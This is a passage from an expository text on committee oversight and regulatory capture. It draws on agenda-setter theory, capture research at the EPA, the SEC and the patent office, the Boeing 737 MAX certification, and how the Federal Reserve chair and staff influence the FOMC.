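Thinking ahead doesn't help Romer and Rosenthal's voter if there is only one vote, because she already knows what will happen if the proposal fails. Another offer would help her. Oregon allowed districts to hold several elections in a year, so a voter who expected a smaller request next month had a reason to reject the first one. Ladha and colleagues assumed that voters did not reason this way. If they do, the setter would benefit from a deadline that prevents a second offer.

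The right to amend would help her even more. If any member of a committee could put a budget of 100 on the ballot, a majority would choose it over 200, and the low reversion point would stop mattering. But someone has to know that 100 is enough to run the schools. A committee that gets all its cost estimates from the setter might have the right to amend and still not know of a workable budget between 0 and 200. This is the gap between formal and real authority that Aghion and Tirole described.

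Laboratory committees often end up about where the majority wants. *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) compared simple majority rule with a closed rule, which restricts members' ability to put forward alternatives. In all cases, the *core* predicted the committees' choices fairly well. The core is the set of options that no group with the power to change the outcome would want to swap for something else. Under simple majority rule, the core contains the options that no majority would abandon, so a chair should not expect to move such a committee very far. Under a closed rule, fewer groups can change the outcome, which leaves more room for results that suit whoever controls the proposals. The experiment is therefore evidence that chairs are not all-powerful, but it does not show that procedure is unimportant.

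Trading votes can give a chair influence that simple theory rules out. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports an experiment in which three-person committees voted on three proposals, one after another. Each proposal gave a different member six points and took two from each of the others. Purely selfish members would vote down all three, whatever the order. But if all three passed, each member would gain two points overall, so members had a reason to support one another's proposals.

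Members could not talk or make binding promises, but many traded votes, which favoured earlier proposals. When a chair chose the order and everyone could see how the others voted, members supported proposals that would cost them points 75 percent of the time if the proposal came first, 51 percent if second and 28 percent if last. By the last vote, members had no later proposal of their own for which they might need a favour. Chairs worked this out and put their own proposal first in 61 percent of cases.

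The other members did little to punish the chairs. Those whose proposals came last were somewhat less willing to support the chair, mainly when votes were secret, but the tactic remained profitable. The chairs were not entirely greedy either, and in secret ballots they returned support more often than other members did. Fischbacher and Schudy contrast their results with an earlier experiment in which members' preferences were private and voting was secret. Chairs there used the agenda to signal their priorities, and there was little room for trading votes. Open voting usually helps hold people to account, but in Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment it also helped the chair see who deserved a favour.

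### If the committee says no, or nothing

The first thing to ask about an overseer is what happens if it says no, even before how clever or well informed it is. Suppose a hospital committee has to approve each new version of the software that schedules operations. The committee will put up with a great deal if rejecting a version means going back to paper, but it can be fussy if the hospital would just keep the version approved last time. A rate-setting committee is usually in the easier position, because it can leave interest rates where they are until the next meeting.

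Even if a committee can easily say no, it also needs the right to raise a matter itself when it wants something to change. If it thinks the current software is bad but only the supplier can propose a replacement, the supplier can keep that software in place by proposing nothing.

Under some rules, a proposal takes effect unless the committee objects within, say, 30 days. If the committee never gets round to it, the reversion point is the proposal itself, and 2m − q no longer limits what the setter can get. An optimizer that sends proposals faster than the committee can read them will then get the unread ones approved automatically. If silence counts as rejection instead, sending that many proposals gains the optimizer nothing directly, although the committee may start approving proposals without reading them as the backlog grows.

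The setter's power also depends on who controls the reversion point. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes it and the setter can't change it. An optimizer that runs things between meetings often can change it. In the formula, lowering q by one unit raises the most the committee will accept by one unit. The software supplier would therefore gain by letting the old version stop working, and so would a department that let the old bridge rust.

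## How do regulators come to serve the firms they regulate?

A regulator has most of the powers that Oregon's school voters lacked. It writes its own proposals, can amend them, and can usually take up a problem without anyone's permission. Firms still sometimes get the rules they want, and there are several competing explanations of how.

George Stigler's explanation, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), is that firms have more reason than the public to pay attention to regulation. Suppose a licensing rule keeps new trucking firms off the roads and costs each of 10 million households $2 a year. If that money goes to ten existing firms, each gains $2 million a year, more than enough to pay for a lobbyist. Households have little reason to fight over $2, and most will never hear of the rule. The firms can help supply the votes and campaign money that politicians need, so politicians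 give them the rule.

Under this theory, nobody has to fool the regulator, and the agency may have served the industry from the start. The theory explains licences and price controls better than it explains laws that passed despite industry opposition. If small, organised groups always beat large, scattered ones, Congress would probably not have passed strict air pollution laws or opened airlines and trucking to competition around 1980.

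Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) treats the agency as separate from the legislature that oversees it. Suppose a utility needs either $60 million or $100 million a year to operate, and Congress doesn't know which. To keep the service running in both cases, Congress has to allow $100 million, so a low-cost utility keeps $40 million it didn't need. The agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low, which it can hide but not forge. A low-cost utility would pay up to $40 million for the agency's silence, perhaps in the form of later jobs for its officials.

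Congress has two ways to stop this deal. Favours are an inefficient form of payment, so suppose each dollar the utility spends on them is worth only 50 cents to the officials. Congress can then outbid the utility by paying the agency a little over $20 million for the proof. It can also make the agency's silence less valuable to the utility by tying the utility's revenue more closely to its costs, although this weakens the utility's reason to save money. In this model, a group's power depends both on how much it has at stake and on whether it gains from the agency's silence. A consumer group that wants the proof published gains nothing by paying an honest agency, which would publish it anyway.

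### What an interested expert can tell a regulator

A firm may also advise the regulator directly. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such advice can convey when the adviser faces no penalty for lying and nobody can check the advice.

Suppose the lowest pollution level a factory can achieve is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the firm knows the number. The regulator wants to set the limit at that level, and the firm wants it 10 points looser. If the regulator believed the firm's report, the firm would add 10 to the true number. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the firm would add more, and soon the regulator could no longer infer the true level from a precise number.

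Vague reports can still be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the firm reports only whether the achievable level is below or above 30, and the regulator sets the limit in the middle of the reported range, at 15 or 65. A firm whose true level is 30 would like a limit of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to lie. Firms below 30 prefer the limit of 15, and firms above 30 prefer 65. If the two sides disagreed by only 1 point, the firm could credibly report which of seven ranges its level falls in, but if they disagreed by 25 points or more, it could convey nothing.

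The regulator in this model loses precision, but its limits are not biased on average. The average limit is 50, the same as the average achievable level, because the regulator knows the firm's bias and allows for it. So dependence on an interested expert isn't enough for capture. The regulator must also fail to discount the advice properly, or have something to lose by rejecting it.

In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner introduced the idea of *information capture*, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises as regulated parties using the volume and complexity of information to gain control over decisions. When a US agency proposes a rule, it has to consider the public's comments, and a court can send the rule back if the agency dismisses one arbitrarily. A large firm can submit another 200 pages of technical objections at little expense,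 but the agency's staff have to work through them, and any point they handle badly may lead to a lawsuit.

The same volume of paperwork drives away the firm's opponents. A health charity may not have the staff to follow a long technical rule. If it doesn't file a detailed comment in time, it usually loses the right to challenge the rule in court, so the agency faces legal threats from only one side. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm benefits when information stays hidden, whereas here it benefits from supplying too much information. A firm can do both, for instance by hiding an awkward test result in a long submission.

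James Kwak, also a law professor, proposed a subtler route, which he called *cultural capture*. Officials may identify with the people they regulate, defer to people whose success or education they admire, or hear one side's arguments more often because they know the people making them. This matters most where the evidence is unclear and an official must rely on someone's judgement.

An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, applies the idea to lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets. None of the enforcement lawyers its author identified as working there in 2015 left for the traditional practice of suing companies on behalf of shareholders. This fits Kwak's account, but pay or specialised skills could also explain it. Cultural capture is generally hard to distinguish from honest agreement, since an official who thinks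 like a banker may sometimes be right.

### Who talks to the agency

The most detailed evidence on information capture comes from *Rulemaking in the Shade* by Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), who followed 90 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Each rule covered a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. They chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting bribes, cosy relationships and the lure of industry jobs. If its rules still leaned toward industry, the rulemaking procedure was a more likely cause.

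Before the EPA published a proposal, it recorded an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. The agency's formal requests for information from firms produced another 86 written exchanges per rule. Once the comment period opened, industry filed an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups filed 2.4. Industry commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half.

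A rule meant to give the public a fair hearing seems to have made this worse. Courts require an agency to seek comments again if it changes a proposal too much, so officials try to finish bargaining over everything important before they publish, when the law does not require them to record whom they talk to.

The comments raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of those changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules that drew more industry comments had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

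These counts are less precise than they look. Law students classified the changes, and their reliability score fell as low as 0.36 on some categories. Wagner, Barnes and Peters regarded anything well below 0.75 as weak. The students also could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. An agency that expects to make concessions may start with a stricter proposal than it wants, in which case the 83 percent figure would exaggerate the firms' success.

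Some concessions will also have corrected real mistakes. One EPA official told Cary Coglianese, in an interview later quoted by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, that without industry's help the agency would be "writing rules that are ridiculous". Industry also gets involved before the first draft, so nobody can compare the proposal with what the EPA would have proposed on its own.

Bargaining continues after the final rule is published. About 70 percent of the 90 rules were later revised at least once, mostly without public comment. Coglianese describes a rule on wood preservatives that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, only three of which went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won changes during the comment period but did not join the lawsuit, which then undercut those changes.

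Other studies find a similar tilt toward business across a wider range of agencies. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and their influence grew as their share of comments rose. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules under review by the White House budget office. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did.

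Some results point the other way. An earlier study by Marissa Golden found that agencies resisted major changes to rules and, when they did make them, tended to side with a rule's supporters. Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, as described by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-funded groups while rejecting their requests, apparently to protect the rule in court. In their own data on federal AI consultations, Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in submissions of the same length.

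Complexity and deadlines don't always help firms, because agencies can also use procedure against lobbyists. The political scientist Rachel Potter told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, about her research on how agencies use their control over rulemaking to insulate themselves. An agency can make a complicated rule harder for critics to challenge by choosing when to publish it and how long to accept comments.

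### Officials who later work for the industry

In a *revolving door*, officials come from the industry they regulate or leave for jobs in it. Laffont and Tirole's model suggests that officials may go easy on a future employer. Economists have tested this in two US agencies and found quite different results.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners leave for much higher-paying jobs at law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners know which firm filed each application because its name is on the correspondence. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

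Patent examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to approve applications from firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from comparisons that account for how lenient each examiner is and how successful each firm is overall. The patent office assigns applications to examiners within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not choose a favourite firm's best applications.

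An examiner might favour a firm out of genuine respect for it and later join it for the same reason. Several further tests make this explanation less likely:

- Examiners were also more lenient toward other firms near their later employer, where they might have hoped to work. In the strictest comparison, firms in the same postal district got a boost of 5 points.
- The favouritism was stronger in years when law firms were hiring many examiners.
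- Examiners who later left were more lenient toward firms near their old university, a tie that existed before they made any decisions. Examiners who stayed at the agency were not.
- Patents that examiners granted to their later employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

This is about as close as the research gets to showing a regulator's decisions shifting in a firm's favor, although Tabakovic and Wollmann note that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same evidence as an explicit deal.

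The law requires a senior examiner to review every application, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this check on bad decisions mostly a rubber stamp. These supervisors have their own cases, and rejecting a junior examiner's work slows their unit's output. An examiner can also wait until the end of a reporting cycle and submit so many cases at once that the supervisor has no time to read them, which is the kind of overload that Aghion and Tirole modelled.

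deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, found nearly the opposite. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. If these lawyers had been currying favour, their cases should have ended more gently. If they wanted to advertise their skill, the cases should have ended more harshly.

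The researchers measured toughness by the money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. Lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but did not differ on the other two measures. The differences were larger for lawyers who joined firms specialising in defending clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

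Some outcomes, however, were weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, or when those firms employed many former SEC staff. The study also could not include investigations that the SEC dropped without filing charges, where a favour would be easiest to hide. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

The two studies can both be right, because future employers want different things. A law firm that files patents benefits whenever an examiner approves its applications, while a law firm that defends companies against the SEC may prefer to hire somebody who has shown they can win a hard case. The studies also made different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare one examiner's treatment of different firms. DeHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers with one another, which could miss a lawyer who was tough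 on average but did a favour for one future employer.

Banning officials from industry jobs could backfire. At the SEC, a ban might remove a reason to work hard. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn that restrictions at the patent office could deter talented recruits, and they don't use their findings to recommend any.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing another 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model as safe two years earlier.

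Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

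Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees check parts of a design on its behalf, while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had only 47 staff, according to the trade outlet World of Aviation, and its engineers had to divide their time between certifying aircraft and overseeing the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that the arrangement did not ensure that those employees were independent enough.

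The watchdog also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the simulator result.

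Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because it was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could learn to fly from a computer course, without expensive simulator sessions. It made MCAS more powerful late in development and got the FAA to agree to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

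Withheld information is only part of the explanation. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about MCAS, and its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency sent pilots emergency instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. House investigators also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. When the FAA was testing the redesigned system, Boeing improperly influenced simulator trials of pilot reaction times, according to Senate Commerce Committee investigators.

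Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including any that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and the Act makes it illegal for managers to interfere with that employee's work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on a critical design feature. Congress kept delegation because the FAA had far too few engineers to do without it.

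### Was it capture?

The House committee's majority staff blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture" of the FAA. In their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that people use this diagnosis far too freely, and that many supposed cases rest on little more than a bad outcome that suited an industry. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter for the narrower point that a rule can match a group's wishes even if that group hasn't captured the regulator.

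An earlier model of Carpenter's shows that a drug regulator can seem to favour large, established firms even if it cares only about avoiding mistakes. It may approve their products sooner because it knows more about them, which looks like favouritism to a small rival.

Carpenter therefore asks anyone alleging capture to show three things. They must state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could contradict. They must show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. And they must show that the industry intended this shift and caused much of it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish *strong capture*, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from *weak capture*, in which regulation still helps but less than it should.

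The public interest is unusually clear in the Boeing case, and there is some evidence of what a better-informed FAA would have decided. When the agency let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare two sensors and pilots to train in a simulator. Two crashes and a worldwide outcry influenced that decision as well as better information, but an FAA with the full safety assessments seems very unlikely to have accepted the original design.

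Boeing's intent is also well documented, at least for hiding MCAS, but hiding one system from a regulator is closer to deception than to capture. The FAA never received the simulator result. If it would have acted on that result, its judgement was sound. The watchdog found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and it blamed gaps in guidance and communication and weak oversight. A badly designed process and too few staff can produce a terrible decision even if nobody's loyalties have changed.

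The better evidence of capture comes from decisions in which the FAA already had the information, such as managers overruling specialists or letting Boeing influence the later simulator trials. These decisions suggest a lasting habit of deference, but it is harder to show who caused it. In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law, supported by the aerospace industry, that pushed the FAA to delegate more. If the industry captured anyone in that episode, it may have been Congress rather than the FAA.

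By Carpenter's standard, the case for capture is plausible but incomplete. Even if capture occurred, it would be weak capture, because few passengers would prefer to fly without an FAA.

### Do faster industries capture more?

None of these studies compares capture in fast-changing and slow-changing industries. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that rapid technological change makes regulatory capture worse. Legislatures and agencies move slowly, respond to organised interests and lack detailed knowledge of new technology, so the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. His remedy is to write fewer laws about particular technologies and rely on general ones, such as those against fraud. He draws on history and theory, but does not test whether capture increases with the pace of change.

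The air pollution rules suggest that industry can dominate rulemaking even when its technology changes slowly. Coke oven technology does, yet industry dominated the EPA's early contacts on those rules. Industry also submitted 81 percent of the comments, compared with 57 percent in Yackee and Yackee's broader sample. Money and inside knowledge of the factories are enough to explain much of this.

Rapid change may still have contributed to the Boeing case. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing got the MAX approved as an amendment to that certificate. The watchdog found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in an existing model. It recommended updating the rule on changed aircraft, which its website still lists as unfinished. The FAA's procedures had fallen behind the product, so the agency relied more on Boeing's account of what was new.

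One way to test whether speed makes capture worse is to follow a single regulator as its workload rises and falls. This would be better than comparing industries, because the ones that change quickly also tend to be rich, complicated and short of independent experts. The patent office looks promising, since it assigns applications almost at random and its supervisors get a rush of cases at the end of each reporting cycle. If examiners favoured their future employers more during the rush, that would be decent evidence that speed does make capture worse.

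## Do central bank committees steer their chair and staff?

A committee that sets interest rates should be harder to capture than a pollution regulator, because its members know a lot of economics and the people who brief them have no factories to protect. But the members get much of their information from a staff of hundreds, and the chair has more influence than the other members over what they discuss.

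When every post is filled, nineteen people take part in Federal Open Market Committee meetings: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. The governors and the New York president always vote, and the other presidents take turns holding four more votes. The chair works with the committee's secretariat on the agenda. The chair also runs the Board, whose staff write the forecasts and a set of policy options.

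From 1964 to 2010, the staff presented their analysis of the economy in the Greenbook, which participants received the week before each meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*. They set out the menu of policy options in the Bluebook. The staff now put the same material in Tealbook A and Tealbook B.

### How often the chair wins

Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, went through the transcripts of 268 committee meetings between 1966 and 1990. For each person at each meeting, they recorded their preferred interest-rate change and the reasons they gave. Of the 4,772 records, 3,008 included a preferred change. They stopped at 1990 because Alan Greenspan, then chair, decided in 1993 to publish the transcripts, which made later discussions more guarded.

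They then measured how closely the committee's decisions followed each person's wishes. A *passthrough* of 1 means that when someone wanted a rise one point larger, the decision was one point larger on average.

| Participant | Passthrough of one person's preference | Passthrough of the group's average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Governors and New York president | 0.42 | 0.56 |
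| Other presidents with a vote | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Presidents without a vote | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The chair's passthrough is much higher than the governors', although the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 1.2. A single governor has about half the chair's passthrough. The governors' average preference has about two-thirds of it, probably because averaging removes individual quirks.

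Passthrough for presidents without a vote was 0.34, which did not differ significantly from that of presidents who could vote. Some non-voters may have persuaded their colleagues. But voters and non-voters were also reacting to the same economy, so when inflation jumped, the non-voters wanted higher rates and the committee usually raised them. Much of anyone's passthrough may therefore reflect agreement rather than power.

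The rest of the chair's lead doesn't prove that she controls the committee either. Suppose a chair privately wants to raise rates by 0.75 points, but learns from calls before the meeting that most members will accept only 0.25. She proposes 0.25 and the committee agrees. Her passthrough at that meeting looks perfect, although the committee kept her from proposing the increase she wanted. Howes and colleagues used each person's final stated preference, so a chair who gave way during the discussion would also look like one who had won.

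Their evidence on dissent is more worrying. On average, about 18 percent of participants wanted a rate at least a quarter of a point away from the committee's choice, and about 10 percent wanted one at least half a point away. But voters dissented only 8 percent of the time. A gap of a full percentage point raised the chance of dissent by only about 6 percentage points. Who chaired the committee mattered at least as much. Compared with William McChesney Martin's time, members were about 5 percentage points more likely to dissent under Paul Volcker or Greenspan, and almost 12 more likely under William Miller.

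Members who dissented also had less influence afterwards. Each dissent in the previous four meetings went with a drop of almost 20 percent in a member's passthrough. Howes and colleagues think the chair may be punishing dissenters, which would help explain why so few members dissent. A more innocent explanation they offer is that members dissent when they see the committee moving away from them and don't expect to stop it. In that case, the loss of influence comes before the dissent. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak, since the estimated effect of having dissented at all is no longer significant with the most controls.

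Winning over colleagues seems to help only a little. Each additional approving mention of a voting member, net of critical ones, was associated with about 5 percent more passthrough. Apart from the chair, the most frequently mentioned members got about two net approving mentions per meeting.

Governors dissented even less often after the period that Howes and colleagues studied. No governor dissented between Mark Olson in 2005 and Michelle Bowman in 2024, according to Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented together*. That is a long time for independent appointees to agree with the chair in public, especially as it includes the financial crisis.

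### Do the members know anything the staff don't?

If the chair doesn't control the committee, the staff still might, because they supply the forecasts. Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, tested whether the members' own forecasts contained anything useful that the staff's did not. Members made forecasts twice a year and could see the staff's numbers first. The test looks for the combination of the two that best predicts what happened:

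outcome = a + b × (staff forecast) + c × (committee forecast)

If the best combination of the two forecasts gives the staff's a weight (b) of 1 and the committee's a weight (c) of 0, anyone who has the staff forecast can ignore the committee's. Romer and Romer found almost exactly this for inflation and unemployment, while the results for economic growth were less clear. Committee members would have forecast about as well by copying the staff.

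But these members did not copy the staff's forecasts, as a captured committee would have. Romer and Romer also found that differences between the two sets of forecasts helped predict unusual changes in interest rates, which suggests that members acted on their own views. Romer and Romer's complaint is that the committee listened to its staff too little, which is nearly the opposite of capture.

Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, disputed the result. They argued that the published committee forecasts are an imperfect measure of what members know, which biases a standard regression. When they corrected for this, the staff forecast still did better on inflation, but neither forecast was statistically significant for unemployment or growth. They also compared the size of the errors and judged the result a tie. The staff were clearly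 better on inflation, the committee was better on growth, and the difference on unemployment was too small to favor either.

The comparison used only 68 forecasts for each variable, from 1979 to 2001, and the staff's and members' forecasts were very similar, so it is difficult to tell which deserve more weight. Franses and colleagues also concluded that the committee has expertise, but their test was weak. It showed that recent inflation, unemployment and growth helped explain the members' forecasts even after accounting for the staff's forecasts. Members were therefore adding something of their own, but it could have made their forecasts better or worse.

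Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that in more recent years policymakers had begun to improve on the staff forecasts, and that they added more when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. This makes sense if staff models work best in ordinary times and experienced people notice unusual conditions sooner. It is also a reason for a committee to keep making its own forecasts through quiet years when they seem to add nothing.

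The members have other sources of information because each Reserve Bank has its own economists. In December 1968, for example, the president of the St. Louis Fed cited research by his own staff suggesting that slowing the growth of the money supply from 6 to 4 percent a year would cut inflation from 4 to 2.5 percent and reduce economic growth by only half a point. By February 1970 he was citing newer St. Louis research that implied nearly the opposite, that faster money growth would raise output with almost no effect on inflation. A second research staff can also be wrong, but it makes the committee less dependent on the first.

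In the transcripts, members who had the same staff forecast often wanted different interest rates. Howes and colleagues trace much of this to disagreement about whether a change in rates would mainly affect prices or output. The staff forecast helped explain why the whole committee wanted higher rates in some years than in others. These findings are consistent with members taking their picture of the economy largely from the staff but deciding for themselves how to respond.

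### Who writes the options

The Bluebook usually offered three options. Whoever drafts the options can make a favourite look moderate by placing it between two less attractive ones. But committee members can ask for an option that isn't listed, unlike the voter in Romer and Rosenthal's setter model. Howes and colleagues found that some members did, so at some meetings participants wanted a larger number of different rates than the Bluebook contained.

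They do not report how often the committee adopted the middle option, but their public data would help someone work it out. Two menus from 2019 show how the committee can end up in the middle. In June, the staff's Alternative A cut interest rates, while Alternative C left them unchanged and kept a promise to be "patient", according to a Federal Reserve briefing document. The committee left rates unchanged but dropped the promise, which put its decision between the two. In October, the middle option in the Federal Reserve (2019) briefing was a quarter-point cut, and the committee chose it.

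Two meetings are too few to show how often members choose the middle option, and even a very high rate wouldn't prove that the staff were in control. Staff who want to be useful will put the decision they expect in the middle of the menu, especially if the chair has already told them what the members will accept. Better evidence would be meetings where most members arrived wanting something else and left with the middle option.

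The staff also tell the committee how their main forecast might be wrong. *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020* (Herbst, Konzem and Scofield, 2026) collects 1,265 scenarios that staff presented to the committee, such as a stock market crash or faster productivity growth. In the first two decades of this century, a typical Greenbook or Tealbook A contained six or seven scenarios, and 88 percent of these documents covered at least three of the four combinations of higher or lower growth with higher or lower inflation.

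Herbst and colleagues then checked which forecast came closest to actual growth and inflation over the following year, looking mainly at the period from 2000 to the start of the pandemic. The staff's main forecast, or *baseline*, was closest 16 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for a forecast picked at random.

The baseline could have been the best single guess despite that result. Suppose the baseline is 2 percent growth and the six scenarios are −1, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5 percent. The baseline comes closest only if growth ends up between 1.5 and 2.5 percent, which might not happen often even if 2 percent has the smallest average error.

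The scenarios sometimes identified the right danger. The most accurate one from June 2006 was called "Housing Slump". But the committee couldn't know in advance which scenario to believe, and even the most accurate ones missed the size of the financial crisis. The staff also chose which risks to include, and from the late 1990s they built most scenarios with a single model of the US economy. Herbst and colleagues leave open whether any of this changed the committee's decisions. They also excluded scenarios that differed only in monetary policy, so their collection can't show whether the staff made some policies look better than others.

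Committee members did not simply adopt the staff's view of the risks. From 2008 to mid-2017, the staff mostly thought growth was more likely to fall short of their forecast than to exceed it. But from 2013 onward, members judged the risks to growth to be balanced.

### When is it legitimate to delegate?

Even a committee that controls its staff might have more power than unelected people should have. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed a set of tests in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He thinks a legislature should hand a task to an independent agency only if:

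- it can state the goal clearly enough to check the results;
- the public's preferences about the goal are reasonably stable;
- elected politicians would find it hard to stick to the policy themselves;
- people have good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge them;
- the agency won't have to make major choices about who gets what or about society's values;
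- the legislature is able to oversee the agency and to judge whether the whole arrangement is working.

He adds that society must be able to reward good policymakers with esteem, since an agency can't rely on profit or re-election to motivate them.

Tucker also has rules for designing the agency. The legislature should set its purposes, powers and procedures. The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion, and enough information for outsiders to evaluate it. Everyone should know in advance who decides what happens in an emergency that tests the limits of the agency's powers. He wants decisions made by a committee whose members each have one vote and serve long, staggered terms, so that no single appointment can suddenly change policy.

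The Federal Reserve meets some of these tests better than others. Controlling inflation is a standard example of a promise that politicians find hard to keep, for the reasons Kydland and Prescott gave. Plenty of economists outside the central bank can criticise its work. The Fed does less well on the first test, since it chose the 2 percent inflation target itself. Each committee member also formally has one vote, but if chairs do punish dissent, the committee doesn't work as a committee of equals.

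### Pressure from elected politicians

Insulation from politics is supposed to protect the committee from a different danger, a politician who wants low interest rates before an election. Congress may change the committee's mandate by passing a law, but a president who pressures the committee is trying to change its decisions without one.

Howes and colleagues found only 215 explicit mentions of outside pressure in 25 years of transcripts, including pressure from financial markets. Members who mentioned pressure from Congress or the president did not want significantly different interest rates from those who didn't. Committee members spoke freely, since they had no reason to think anyone would publish their words.

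But pressure on the chair alone could be enough to sway the committee, even if the chair never mentions it. In late 1971 and 1972, President Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, then Fed chair, for easier monetary policy to help him win re-election. Burns never put it to the committee so directly, but he opened the January 1972 meeting by saying that he would soon have to account to Congress for the central bank's contribution to the president's economic programme, which both parties supported. If pressure works by changing what the chair proposes, counting explicit mentions of it will miss most of it.

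In August 2025, President Trump tried to remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook over allegations, which she denies, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause", and lower courts let her stay while she challenged the removal. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed by 5 votes to 4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court held that the protection is constitutional and that the president had to give Cook notice and a hearing. On the same day, it struck down similar protections for the Federal Trade Commission and held that presidents must generally be able to dismiss senior officials at will.

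Cook said the case was about her refusal to give in to political pressure on interest rates (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). The ruling gives governors real but incomplete protection. The Court required a "substantial threshold" for removal without fully defining it, and it did not decide whether the allegations against Cook would meet it. A president could try again with a proper hearing. The threat of removal might also influence a governor who would rather not spend a year in court, even if the attempt would eventually fail.

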